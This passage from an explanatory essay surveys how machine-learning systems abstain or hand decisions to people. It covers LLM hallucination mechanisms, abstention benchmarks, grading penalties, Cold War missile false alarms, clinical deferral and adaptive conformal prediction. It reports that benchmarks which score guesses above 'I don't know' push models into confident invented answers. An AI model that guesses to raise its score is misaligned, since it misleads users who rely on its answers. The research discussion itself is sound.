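Ortiz's results only partly support this. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 percent, so six frames were evidently enough for most of the questions the model could answer at all. He acknowledges that removing frames does not necessarily remove the relevant information. With the threshold at 0.71, coverage dropped to 53.7 percent and the error rate among the accepted answers was 9.3 percent, almost the same as before, which is how a selective classifier should behave. In the paper's main example of overconfidence, the model misjudges how a brown dog keeps a white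 dog down, but its stated confidence is 0.70, so the threshold would have withheld the answer.

The stable overall figure hid more worrying results for separate kinds of question. On descriptive questions, such as who or what appears in the video, coverage stayed at 81 percent, but errors among the accepted answers rose from 7.4 to 13.6 percent. The samples are small, and this is a rise from 6 errors to 11 in 81 answers, so chance could account for much of it. On questions about the order of events, coverage fell from 53 to 40 percent and errors fell from 17 to 7.5 percent. Consistent errors are also a problem for stated confidence, which need not fall when the model is wrong in the same way every time.

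### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

The network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing a reply, may provide more evidence. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Researchers can train a small classifier to read such information from the activations, using questions for which they have checked the model's answers.

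In principle, a classifier of this kind can catch an error the model makes every time, because it is trained on outside labels and doesn't rely on differences between the model's answers. It works only if the activations behind the error differ from those behind a correct answer. If the model learned a popular misconception in the same way it learned true facts, there may be no difference. The classifier also depends on the questions it was trained on, and other questions may produce different activations.

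In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how recognizing a name affects a model's reply. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated it with a replacement model built from 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and traced how these features influenced one another. They then tested their explanations by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

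When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model, Claude declined to answer. In the replacement model, a group of "can't answer" features seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-name and known-answer features for the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

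This mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such misfires can occur when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different, because the model evidently connected him with the right field. As the familiarity hypothesis would suggest, the signal depended on familiar features being present, even though the model lacked the requested fact.

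The evidence covers a handful of prompts to one model. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to affect the reply. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other mechanisms must be involved. An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's activations that correspond to known and unknown names. Adjusting them could make the model decline questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. Neither study establishes what share of ordinary hallucinations begins this way.

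### Questions without an answer

An invented answer is especially likely to mislead when the question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 questions. It groups the reasons for declining into six kinds, illustrated by the following examples.

| Reason to decline | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody has established the answer | How many fish are alive in the Pacific right now? |
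| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Information that may be out of date | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |
| Subjective question | What is the best Beatles album? |
| Missing facts | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? |
| Unclear intention | What is the population of Springfield? |

Several of these have little to do with distribution shift. A model needs the dog's weight to answer the dog question, even if it saw many similar questions in training. Out-of-date information is a conditional shift, meaning that the correct answer to the same question has changed, so a model can't detect it from the question's wording. However, a model that receives today's date could infer that its information may be old.

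Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. They mainly measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A small language model judged the replies and was correct on 88 percent of a sample that people checked. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing facts. In the Llama 3.1 family, increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from 8 billion to 405 billion had almost no effect on average recall.

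Kirichenko and colleagues also studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained correctly less often, by 24 percent on average. They also did worse in mathematics, which their training had emphasized. When the researchers deleted everything before the final question in one set of problems, the models often made up the missing numbers. The models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but not in their final answer.

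Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining, and on one dataset it abstained less. The other reasoning model showed the same pattern, but raising o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. The evidence for a general effect of reasoning is limited, both because of the o1 results and because the 24 percent figure comes from two pairs of models that are now old.

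Another comparison suggests that the kind of reward matters. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published versions from successive stages of its training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example replies and human preferences, except on questions with missing facts. It then got worse when training rewarded verifiably correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only clear-cut correctness teaches models to give a definite answer even when the question doesn't allow one.

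### Why a guess earns a better grade

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of this incentive, and a separate one for why language models hallucinate in the first place. The first phase of training teaches a model to match the probabilities of a body of text. They show that this produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a certain threshold. The test set consists half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. Apart from small corrections,

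rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier.

If the classifier gets 10 percent of the statements wrong, at least about 20 percent of what the model generates will be false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out an unknown one from the others. According to the proof, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. A model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids these errors, but it doesn't match the training text.

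Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests don't reward declining. They usually award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a poor guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

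They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides gives p > t, so answering improves the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds the target. This is Chow's rule with the loss from abstaining set to 1 − t times the loss from an error. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, but the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of two thirds.

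Suppose two models both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and are unsure about the other 30. The first declines those 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. Under the usual grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the first model scores 70 and the second scores 76. If each wrong answer instead subtracts 3 points, the second model loses 72 points for its 24 wrong answers and scores 4, while the first still scores 70. Developers who choose models by their scores would then prefer the first.

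Like Chow's rule, the scoring rule relies on an estimate of p, so it still favors a false answer if the model is confident enough in it. Penalties during training could lower that confidence on similar questions, if someone has the right answers to grade against. Kalai and colleagues also note that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm of an error, which varies with the application, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every useful reply. Their case for changing the benchmarks rests on the proof and the survey of grading methods, so we can't tell from it how much hallucination would fall.

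Stating a target also works only if the model follows it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to decline unless their confidence exceeded a given percentage. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5 percent of the questions at targets below 80 percent, and only 34.4 percent above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80 percent of the time when the target was 100 percent. Following the instruction exactly would have meant declining every question at that target, since confidence cannot exceed 100 percent.

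### What training and instructions have changed

Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. It matched or outperformed some much larger models, and the paper found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling such questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to output a fixed "I don't know", which researchers can count without a judge model. Its test uses 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 45 percent of them unanswerable, so a model can't do well by declining everything.

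This kind of training could correct a consistent error if the examples include it, but someone has to recognize the error first. The model may also learn to decline answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable examples. Outlier exposure has the same difficulties with images.

Instructions can greatly affect how often a model abstains, without any new training. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt (instructions that the developer puts before the conversation) describing when to decline raised recall without many more unnecessary abstentions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that control robots on instructions including physically impossible and contradictory ones. A defensive prompt raised the average abstention rate from about 12 to 82 percent for GPT 5.4 Mini and from about 19 to 92 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview. A useful robot must also carry out reasonable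 instructions, so evaluating the prompt also requires the rate of unnecessary refusals.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares how often eight current models abstain on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science when the right answer is among the options and when a wrong option has replaced it. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0.0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0 percent for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained about 6 percent of the time and the Claude models 36 to 49 percent. These abstentions are not necessarily mistakes, because a model may not know the answer even when it is among the options.

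Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. All eight models abstained more often, but after correction for the number of tests, the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points). The models therefore differed far more in how readily they answered overall than in how they responded to the missing answer. If Astra had recognized the right option every time it answered in the first condition, removing that option should have raised its abstention rate from 63 to 100 percent. The rate rose to about 74 percent, so Astra still answered roughly a quarter of the questions that no longer had a right option. Terra answered at least 89 percent of them.

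## What takes over when the system abstains?

When a chatbot outputs "I don't know", the user can look for the answer elsewhere. If a system that steers a car or watches for missiles abstains, somebody or something still has to act. Engineers mostly use one of three fallbacks: handing the case to a person, switching to a simpler system, or stopping the machine safely. Chow's rule represents any of these by a fixed penalty, c. In practice, the penalty depends on how much time is left, what information the fallback has that the first system lacked, and what happens if nobody acts.

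### A queue, a car and a missile warning

If a classifier declines a routine chest X-ray, the image joins a queue and a radiologist looks at it later. The radiologist can read the patient's history, compare older images or order another scan. Most patients are no worse off for waiting a few hours. (This doesn't hold for a suspected stroke, or if the queue grows faster than the radiologists can work through it.)

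A car at 100 kilometers per hour covers 28 meters every second. If its driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the road, the car travels about 280 meters in the meantime, and something has to steer it. A simpler system can take over only if it can handle whatever confused the main one. Stopping can also go wrong, because the fallback too depends on a model of the situation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet.

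Waiting is itself a choice after a missile warning. A commander who waits may lose the weapons on the ground if the attack is real, but launching them on a false warning starts a war. Wainstein and colleagues write that the Thule radar could give about 15 minutes of warning, and Wright estimates that a president would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide.

American commanders in the 1960s had a partial solution. They could send bombers up on a doubtful warning and recall them later, but they could not recall a missile. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper report on a false alarm a little over a year after the one at Thule, says military and civilian leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before a final order to attack. The reversible first step therefore gave them much more time than the radar did.

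Such a step has its own risk, because the other side may see it and react. After American bomber crews started their engines during a false alarm in 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond with their own alert and set off a chain reaction. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes a defense official who would not rule it out.

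### Two alarms without a sign of doubt

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control center of Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system. His screen showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. According to the policy institute Chatham House, later assessments found that sunlight had reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

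The console rated the warning at the highest level of reliability. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks after the system identified a target. He doubted that a real alert could have passed them all under the circumstances, so the high rating made him more suspicious, much as a typicality test flags an input whose likelihood is too high.

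The evidence about Thule is less clear. ADC does not explain how the system calculated its alarm level, which may have measured the size of the apparent threat rather than the chance that it was real. The missing impact predictions were a clue that something was wrong, but people had to recognize it.

If Oko's designers had used a version of Chow's rule that called an officer only when the system's confidence fell below 99 percent, the system would have called nobody, because its confidence in the warning was at the top of the scale. Petrov was at the console because an officer had to assess every warning, however confident the system was.

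Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably stop a system from acting on a mistake. If an error in a missile-warning system is a million times as bad as consulting an officer, Chow's rule requires a confidence of at least 99.9999 percent, but a badly mistaken system can exceed that too. It is safer to require a person's judgment whenever the consequences would be grave, whatever the confidence score. This is practical for missile warnings because they are rare, but it would be much harder for a system that processes a million photographs.

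### What people knew that the system did not

The people who doubted the Thule alarm used information that no radar could have supplied. Smith lists some of their reasons: international tensions weren't particularly high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Petrov expected a real first strike to involve more than five missiles and more than one base. He had also spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew the system was unreliable. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles.

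A detector limited to the satellite data could not have used most of this. Engineers could have programmed in a rule about the number of missiles, as Chatham House notes, but programmers can't anticipate every situation that needs one.

Background knowledge can also make a false alarm more convincing. Petrov's alarm came when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. Twenty-five days earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane when their radar lost it and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but the controllers did not reconsider. People were in charge throughout, and they interpreted the unfamiliar aircraft to fit what they already believed.

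Petrov's decision is weak evidence that a human fallback is reliable. He put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50, and he believed that another officer would have passed the warning on. His own interviews are also the main source for the story. It is unclear how close the false alarm came to causing a war. Chatham House reports disagreement over whether the warnings went to the general staff automatically, and says Soviet policy was probably to retaliate only once an attack was under way. The BBC describes retaliation as almost certain.

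Other sensors provided firmer grounds for doubt in the American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, test software put a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's live displays. Robert Gates, who worked for the White House at the time, wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that the other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip inserted missile counts into routine messages, and commanders again stood down because the sensors showed nothing.

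Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told the president that another false alert was possible and that the country had to keep relying on "the human element". The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same errors could have had worse results during a political crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

Smith saw a dilemma for designers. Leaving people out makes a system easier to predict, but including them lets them correct its mistakes. They may also make mistakes themselves, as the operators did in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He pointed out that some systems proposed in 1985 would have made launch decisions within seconds, too fast for anyone to reason, as people did during a false alarm in 1960, that a Soviet attack was unlikely while Khrushchev was in New York.

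### Fifty thousand alarms for 95 real ones

A person can examine an alarm carefully if there are few of them. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95 percent of them while flagging 5 percent of the rest. It flags 95 OOD inputs and 49,995 familiar ones. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of familiar inputs that it flags, then

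share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Here 0.19 percent of the alarms, or about one in 527, are real. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need 835 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 familiar inputs.

Operators had this problem long before neural networks. Wainstein and colleagues describe a 1958 test of the DEW Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic. One type of radar produced some 9,750 alarms. Only 14 percent of them appeared to be genuine, though that is still about 70 times the rate in the example above. Clouds, ice and electronic interference probably caused many of the others. A second type produced up to four false alarms a minute at times, and its operators lost confidence in it.

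A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examines only the 50,090 flagged inputs. It keeps 90 of the 95 real alarms and about 2,500 of the false ones, so 3.5 percent of the remaining alarms are real. A third independent check leaves 86 real alarms and 125 false ones, which raises the share to 41 percent. However, the three checks together miss 14 of the 100 OOD inputs, while the first alone missed five.

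Checks that use the same data can fail together. Petrov compared the readings of several Oko satellites, and they agreed. The alert also passed all 28 or 29 of the system's internal checks. If those checks had been independent and each had stopped only half of all false alarms, fewer than one false alarm in 200 million would have passed them all. This one did, which suggests that a single cause could get a false alarm past many of them at once. The radar operators' report was more valuable because the reflected sunlight could not affect their equipment in the same way.

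### When people receive the difficult cases

Researchers often test selective classifiers as if the person who takes over had unlimited time and always knew the right answer. A Google field study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), showed how different a real handover can be. Emma Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a network checked the photos for signs of diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The network was meant to give results immediately, instead of after the several weeks it took to get a specialist's opinion.

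In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21 percent, because it could not grade them reliably. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, which made good photographs harder to take. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected photograph was readable, but the study's rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist anyway. For some patients this meant a long journey and time off work, even though their eyes might be healthy.

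Rejecting poor images probably prevented some wrong diagnoses, and the network is now old. But an error rate measured only on accepted images would leave out the burden on patients whose images were rejected. Chow's rule would also underestimate that burden if c were set to the price of a specialist's time, because much of it falls on the patient.

What the system tells a person when it abstains can also change that person's answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred to them. They varied whether participants were told about the deferral and whether they saw the system's prediction. People were more accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction. A system abstains where its predictions are least reliable, so showing them can mislead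 the person who has to decide. The experiment tested only one kind of task, and professionals with more time and training might respond differently.

### Alarms that come too late

A fallback can prevent harm only if

detection delay + time to take over < time until harm.

Even an instant alarm doesn't help if a car will hit an obstacle in four seconds and the driver needs ten to take over. SeqRejectron, which stops an imitation learner partway through a task, similarly needs a moment when stopping is still safe. AUROC does not measure whether there is enough time to hand over control or a safe moment to stop.

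In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested ranking and delay separately. They trained a network to land a simulated spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They then ran 20 flights with each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, delayed readings and a stuck engine. Each fault began at step 166 of 500. To calculate the AUROC, they compared each score from a faulty flight with scores from normal flights at the same steps.

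| Detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 87.4% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 83.9% | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 73.0% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 72.0% | 131.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 108.9 |

PEDM, which predicts the spacecraft's next state and measures how far off the closest prediction is, had the best AUROC of the eight detectors but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Each flight had only 334 steps left when a fault began, and a flight with no alarm counted as a 334-step delay. When the fault exaggerated the spacecraft's movements only while the main engine was firing, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps. When the fault exaggerated every movement, PEDM had an AUROC of 92.7 percent and a delay of 297 steps, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 89.9 percent and a delay of only 27 steps.

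The main cause was PEDM's threshold, which Mittag and colleagues had set at the highest score from a separate set of normal data. Scores during a fault were often higher than normal but still below that maximum. In a second paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), they lowered the threshold so that about 5 percent of normal steps exceeded it. PEDM's average delay fell to 12.5 steps.

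The two results are not directly comparable, because the second paper used six simulated tasks and only four kinds of fault, and it left out the four faults that PEDM was slowest to detect in the first paper. But PEDM's average delay on the first paper's other five faults was still about 233 steps, so the new threshold probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The lower threshold also causes many false alarms. If 5 percent of normal steps exceed it, a normal flight of 500 steps produces about 25 alarms, so an engineer could not let the system abort the flight at the first one. A detector that raised alarms on a random 5 percent of steps would have an average delay of only 19 steps, so 12.5 is less impressive than it sounds. Real alarms tend to cluster, though, and some detectors with the same false alarm rate took more than 100 steps.

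Averaging scores over several steps makes them more reliable, but it takes time. The second paper introduced a detector called ACTI, which compares how well two models predict a movement forward and backward in time. At a medium fault severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each score alone raised its AUROC from 92.9 to 96.9 percent but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Whether the improvement is worth the longer delay depends on how soon the fault causes harm, which neither figure measures.

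### What current rules require

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to specify the conditions in which a system should work, monitor whether inputs stay within those conditions in both range and distribution, and alert users when they don't. The guidance is not binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so a person is usually available.

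For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The moonrise at Thule was a hazard of this kind. Manufacturers following the standard are expected to look for dangerous situations they have not yet identified, and to keep looking once the vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar safety principles to AI components, including their data and their monitoring in use. Neither document sets a general detection rate for unfamiliar inputs, so manufacturers have to argue that their own monitoring and fallbacks are good enough.

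The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring abstention. Autonomous weapons must complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon can easily check the time and its position. But if it confidently classifies a school bus as a military vehicle, it may stay within every limit it measures, and so would not be required to consult an operator.

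In *Known Unknowns* (2021), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel argued that military systems will inevitably meet data unlike anything in their development and testing, and that nobody can predict exactly when or how they will fail as a result. Opponents can also change their appearance or behavior on purpose. A detector that works well on accidental changes may do much worse against someone who is trying to look familiar.

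## Can evidence from use correct the detector's assumptions?

Engineers choose the assumptions behind a threshold or a detector before the system meets its real inputs, but they can correct those assumptions afterwards. Smith wrote that reasoning happens within a model but action happens in the world, so acting often shows how good the model was. He added that such correction requires whoever acts to be able to sense the result, assess it, revise the model and recover from the mistake.

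A robot arm that reaches for a wheel can meet all four conditions. If it misses, a force sensor detects that the claw is empty. The software compares this result with where it expected the wheel to be, corrects its estimate of the position and tries again. A classifier that reads X-rays gets no such signal, so somebody has to find out the right diagnosis and record it.

### Adjusting the error target after every outcome

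Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees how often its sets contain the right answer, but only if new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced that assumption with feedback. Their method keeps a working error level a, which determines the size of the sets. At a level of 0.1, the cutoff accepts the misfit scores of 90 percent of the calibration examples. Lowering the level raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger. After each outcome, the level changes according to the rule

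a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035. Below zero, the set contains every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining. Such a set can't miss, so the level rises by 0.005 at a time and returns to zero after seven sets.

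Gibbs and Candès proved that after T outcomes

|misses / T − α| ≤ (max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a target and starting level of 0.1, a step of 0.05 and 1,000 outcomes, the miss rate differs from the target by at most 0.95 / 50 = 0.019. The proof only requires counting misses. The level can't fall below −0.05, because below 0 the set contains everything and never misses. It can't rise above 1.05, because above 1 the set is empty and always misses. If exactly 100 of the 1,000 sets miss, the level ends where it started. Each additional miss leaves it 0.05 lower, and it can fall by at most 0.15, so there can be at most 103 misses. The upper limit likewise means there must be at least 81.

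This argument does not depend on the inputs, so the count would hold even if an opponent chose every image after seeing the current level. The proof does assume that a set of all possible answers contains the right one. This is true when the answer is a number and the set can include every number, but not when the image shows a truck and the classifier knows only cats, dogs and horses. If only trucks arrived, the level would keep falling and every set would be wrong. Engineers can avoid this by treating a set that contains every known class as a handover to a person instead of an answer.

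The guarantee does not protect any particular case. Suppose every tenth patient has a rare disease whose score is always too low to enter the set, and the sets for the other nine always include the correct diagnosis. The level rises by 0.045 over the nine patients, then falls by 0.045 at the tenth, returning to 0.1. The error rate is exactly the promised 10 percent, but no patient with the rare disease ever gets a set that includes it. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) contrasts it with the stricter requirement that coverage be right at each point in time.

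In practice, the method adapted well to gradual and sudden changes. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how strongly stock prices would fluctuate each day, with a target of 90 percent coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, a method with a fixed level often failed to cover the fluctuations in the stock price of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method stayed near its target. It also did well on all 11 other stocks they examined. In a second test, they predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 counties, taken from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply at each new time zone, but the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90 percent.

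These tests used a step of 0.005, which keeps the sets from changing size abruptly. With that step, the bound shrinks to 0.019 only after about 9,500 outcomes, so the results were better than it guarantees. The good results also depended on a suitable misfit score. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each stock error by the predicted fluctuation, coverage varied widely even with the adaptive method.

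The method handles revision, one of Smith's conditions, by changing one number, but it relies on people or the setting for the rest. It must receive the correct answer after every prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) addresses the problem of inaccurate answers. If reviewers notice only half of the misses, the recorded error rate approaches 10 percent while the true rate approaches 20. The prediction sets grow only after a miss, so people must be able to tolerate the misses.

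### What new labels can repair

Many systems never receive the right answer for most of their inputs, but engineers can still check a random sample of the systems' answers, including those the detector did not flag. At the second hospital described earlier, the classifier was wrong 15 percent of the time instead of the expected 2. Suppose a doctor checks 40 randomly chosen answers and raises an alarm if at least four are wrong. This test has an 87 percent chance of catching the problem and a less than 1 percent chance of a false alarm at the original hospital. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent with similar reliability would take more than 2,500 checks.

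In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a selective classifier can recover after a shift. They used CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. The classifier had to recognize what each user wanted, but some requests were out of scope, meaning they fit none of its classes. The target was at least 90 percent accuracy on the requests it answered.

The first test raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30 percent. A system that kept its old threshold was then right on only 75.3 percent of the requests it answered. Reweighting can correct for such a change by weighting each calibration example by the new share of its kind divided by the old share. If out-of-scope requests rise from 6 percent of the calibration data to 30 percent of current requests, each one counts five times, and each ordinary request counts 70/94, or 0.74 times. Engineers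 then choose a new threshold from the weighted examples. They need to know the new shares or estimate them with a classifier that tells old requests from new ones.

The researchers also kept the requests the same but changed some of the right answers, so that a fraction of the confident correct answers became errors. Reweighting can't repair this conditional shift, and only new labels reveal it. If a kind of request makes up 2 percent of both the old and the new traffic, its weight stays at 1 even if the right answer to it has changed.

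| Change | Repair | Accuracy among answered requests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting, shares known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting, shares estimated | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift, severity 5% | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional shift, severity 10% | New labels | No answers | 0% |

Reweighting with estimated shares kept more coverage but missed the 90 percent target. Using new labels met the target at a severity of 5 percent, but coverage fell by roughly half. At 10 percent, the system abstained on everything. This makes sense if about a tenth of even the most confident answers are now wrong, because raising the threshold would no longer remove the errors.

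The system also has to detect when it needs new labels. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5 percent of the traffic. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5 percent severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, users have already received many of the wrong answers.

Proving that a repaired system meets its target takes even more labels. Suppose the target error rate is 10 percent, the true rate is 5 percent, and engineers accept a 5 percent risk of wrongly certifying the system. They need 179 labeled examples from the inputs it answered to have an 80 percent chance of certifying it. Certifying 50 groups of users separately takes 450 examples per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9 percent, each group needs 13,407 examples, because a rate that close to the target is hard to distinguish from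 one above it.

Merging groups reduces these numbers but can hide a group with a high error rate inside a larger one. In a test with another collection of requests, Priye and colleagues kept the groups meaningful by forbidding mergers between subject areas, and certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

### Updating on labeled batches

Developers can also use new labels to retrain the classifier. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined retraining with abstention and monitoring in a procedure for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topics of a customer's message. They mainly tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Without retraining, the smaller model's accuracy was 73.3 percent on familiar tasks but 18.4 percent on Banking77, where it had to sort messages from bank customers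 into 77 categories.

One of the monitor's several tests needed no labels. It compared how often the language model chose each option in the last 50 cases with how often it had before. When the researchers changed the mix of news topics, this test detected 95 to 99 percent of the changes after about 36 cases. Tests based on confidence or on the text's features detected at most 1 percent, because each article still looked ordinary. Detecting these changes was of limited use because the new mix did not reduce accuracy. Like reweighting, the test can't detect a conditional shift in which the language model keeps choosing the same options while the right answers change.

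After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge exam questions, where the smaller language model was often confidently wrong, the switch lowered that model's share of streams with an error rate above the 10 percent target from 98 to 44 percent. For the larger model, the share fell only from 100 to 84 percent.

In the retraining tests, each new task came with 300 labeled training examples and 260 more for checking the result. The procedure keeps an update only if the updated model gives significantly more right answers on 80 new examples and its accuracy on earlier tasks falls by no more than 5 points. At first, Saeed and colleagues retrained only when the inputs looked different or accuracy had dropped. That rule skipped a task on which the smaller model was no worse than before but could have improved a lot.

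Over three new tasks and a control stage with no shift, the procedure brought the smaller model to an average accuracy of 70.5 percent, compared with 66.3 to 68.1 percent for five other ways of retraining. In each of three runs, it accepted all the useful updates and rejected the useless one. Most of the gain came from the training itself, especially from mixing in examples of earlier tasks. Removing the acceptance test lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

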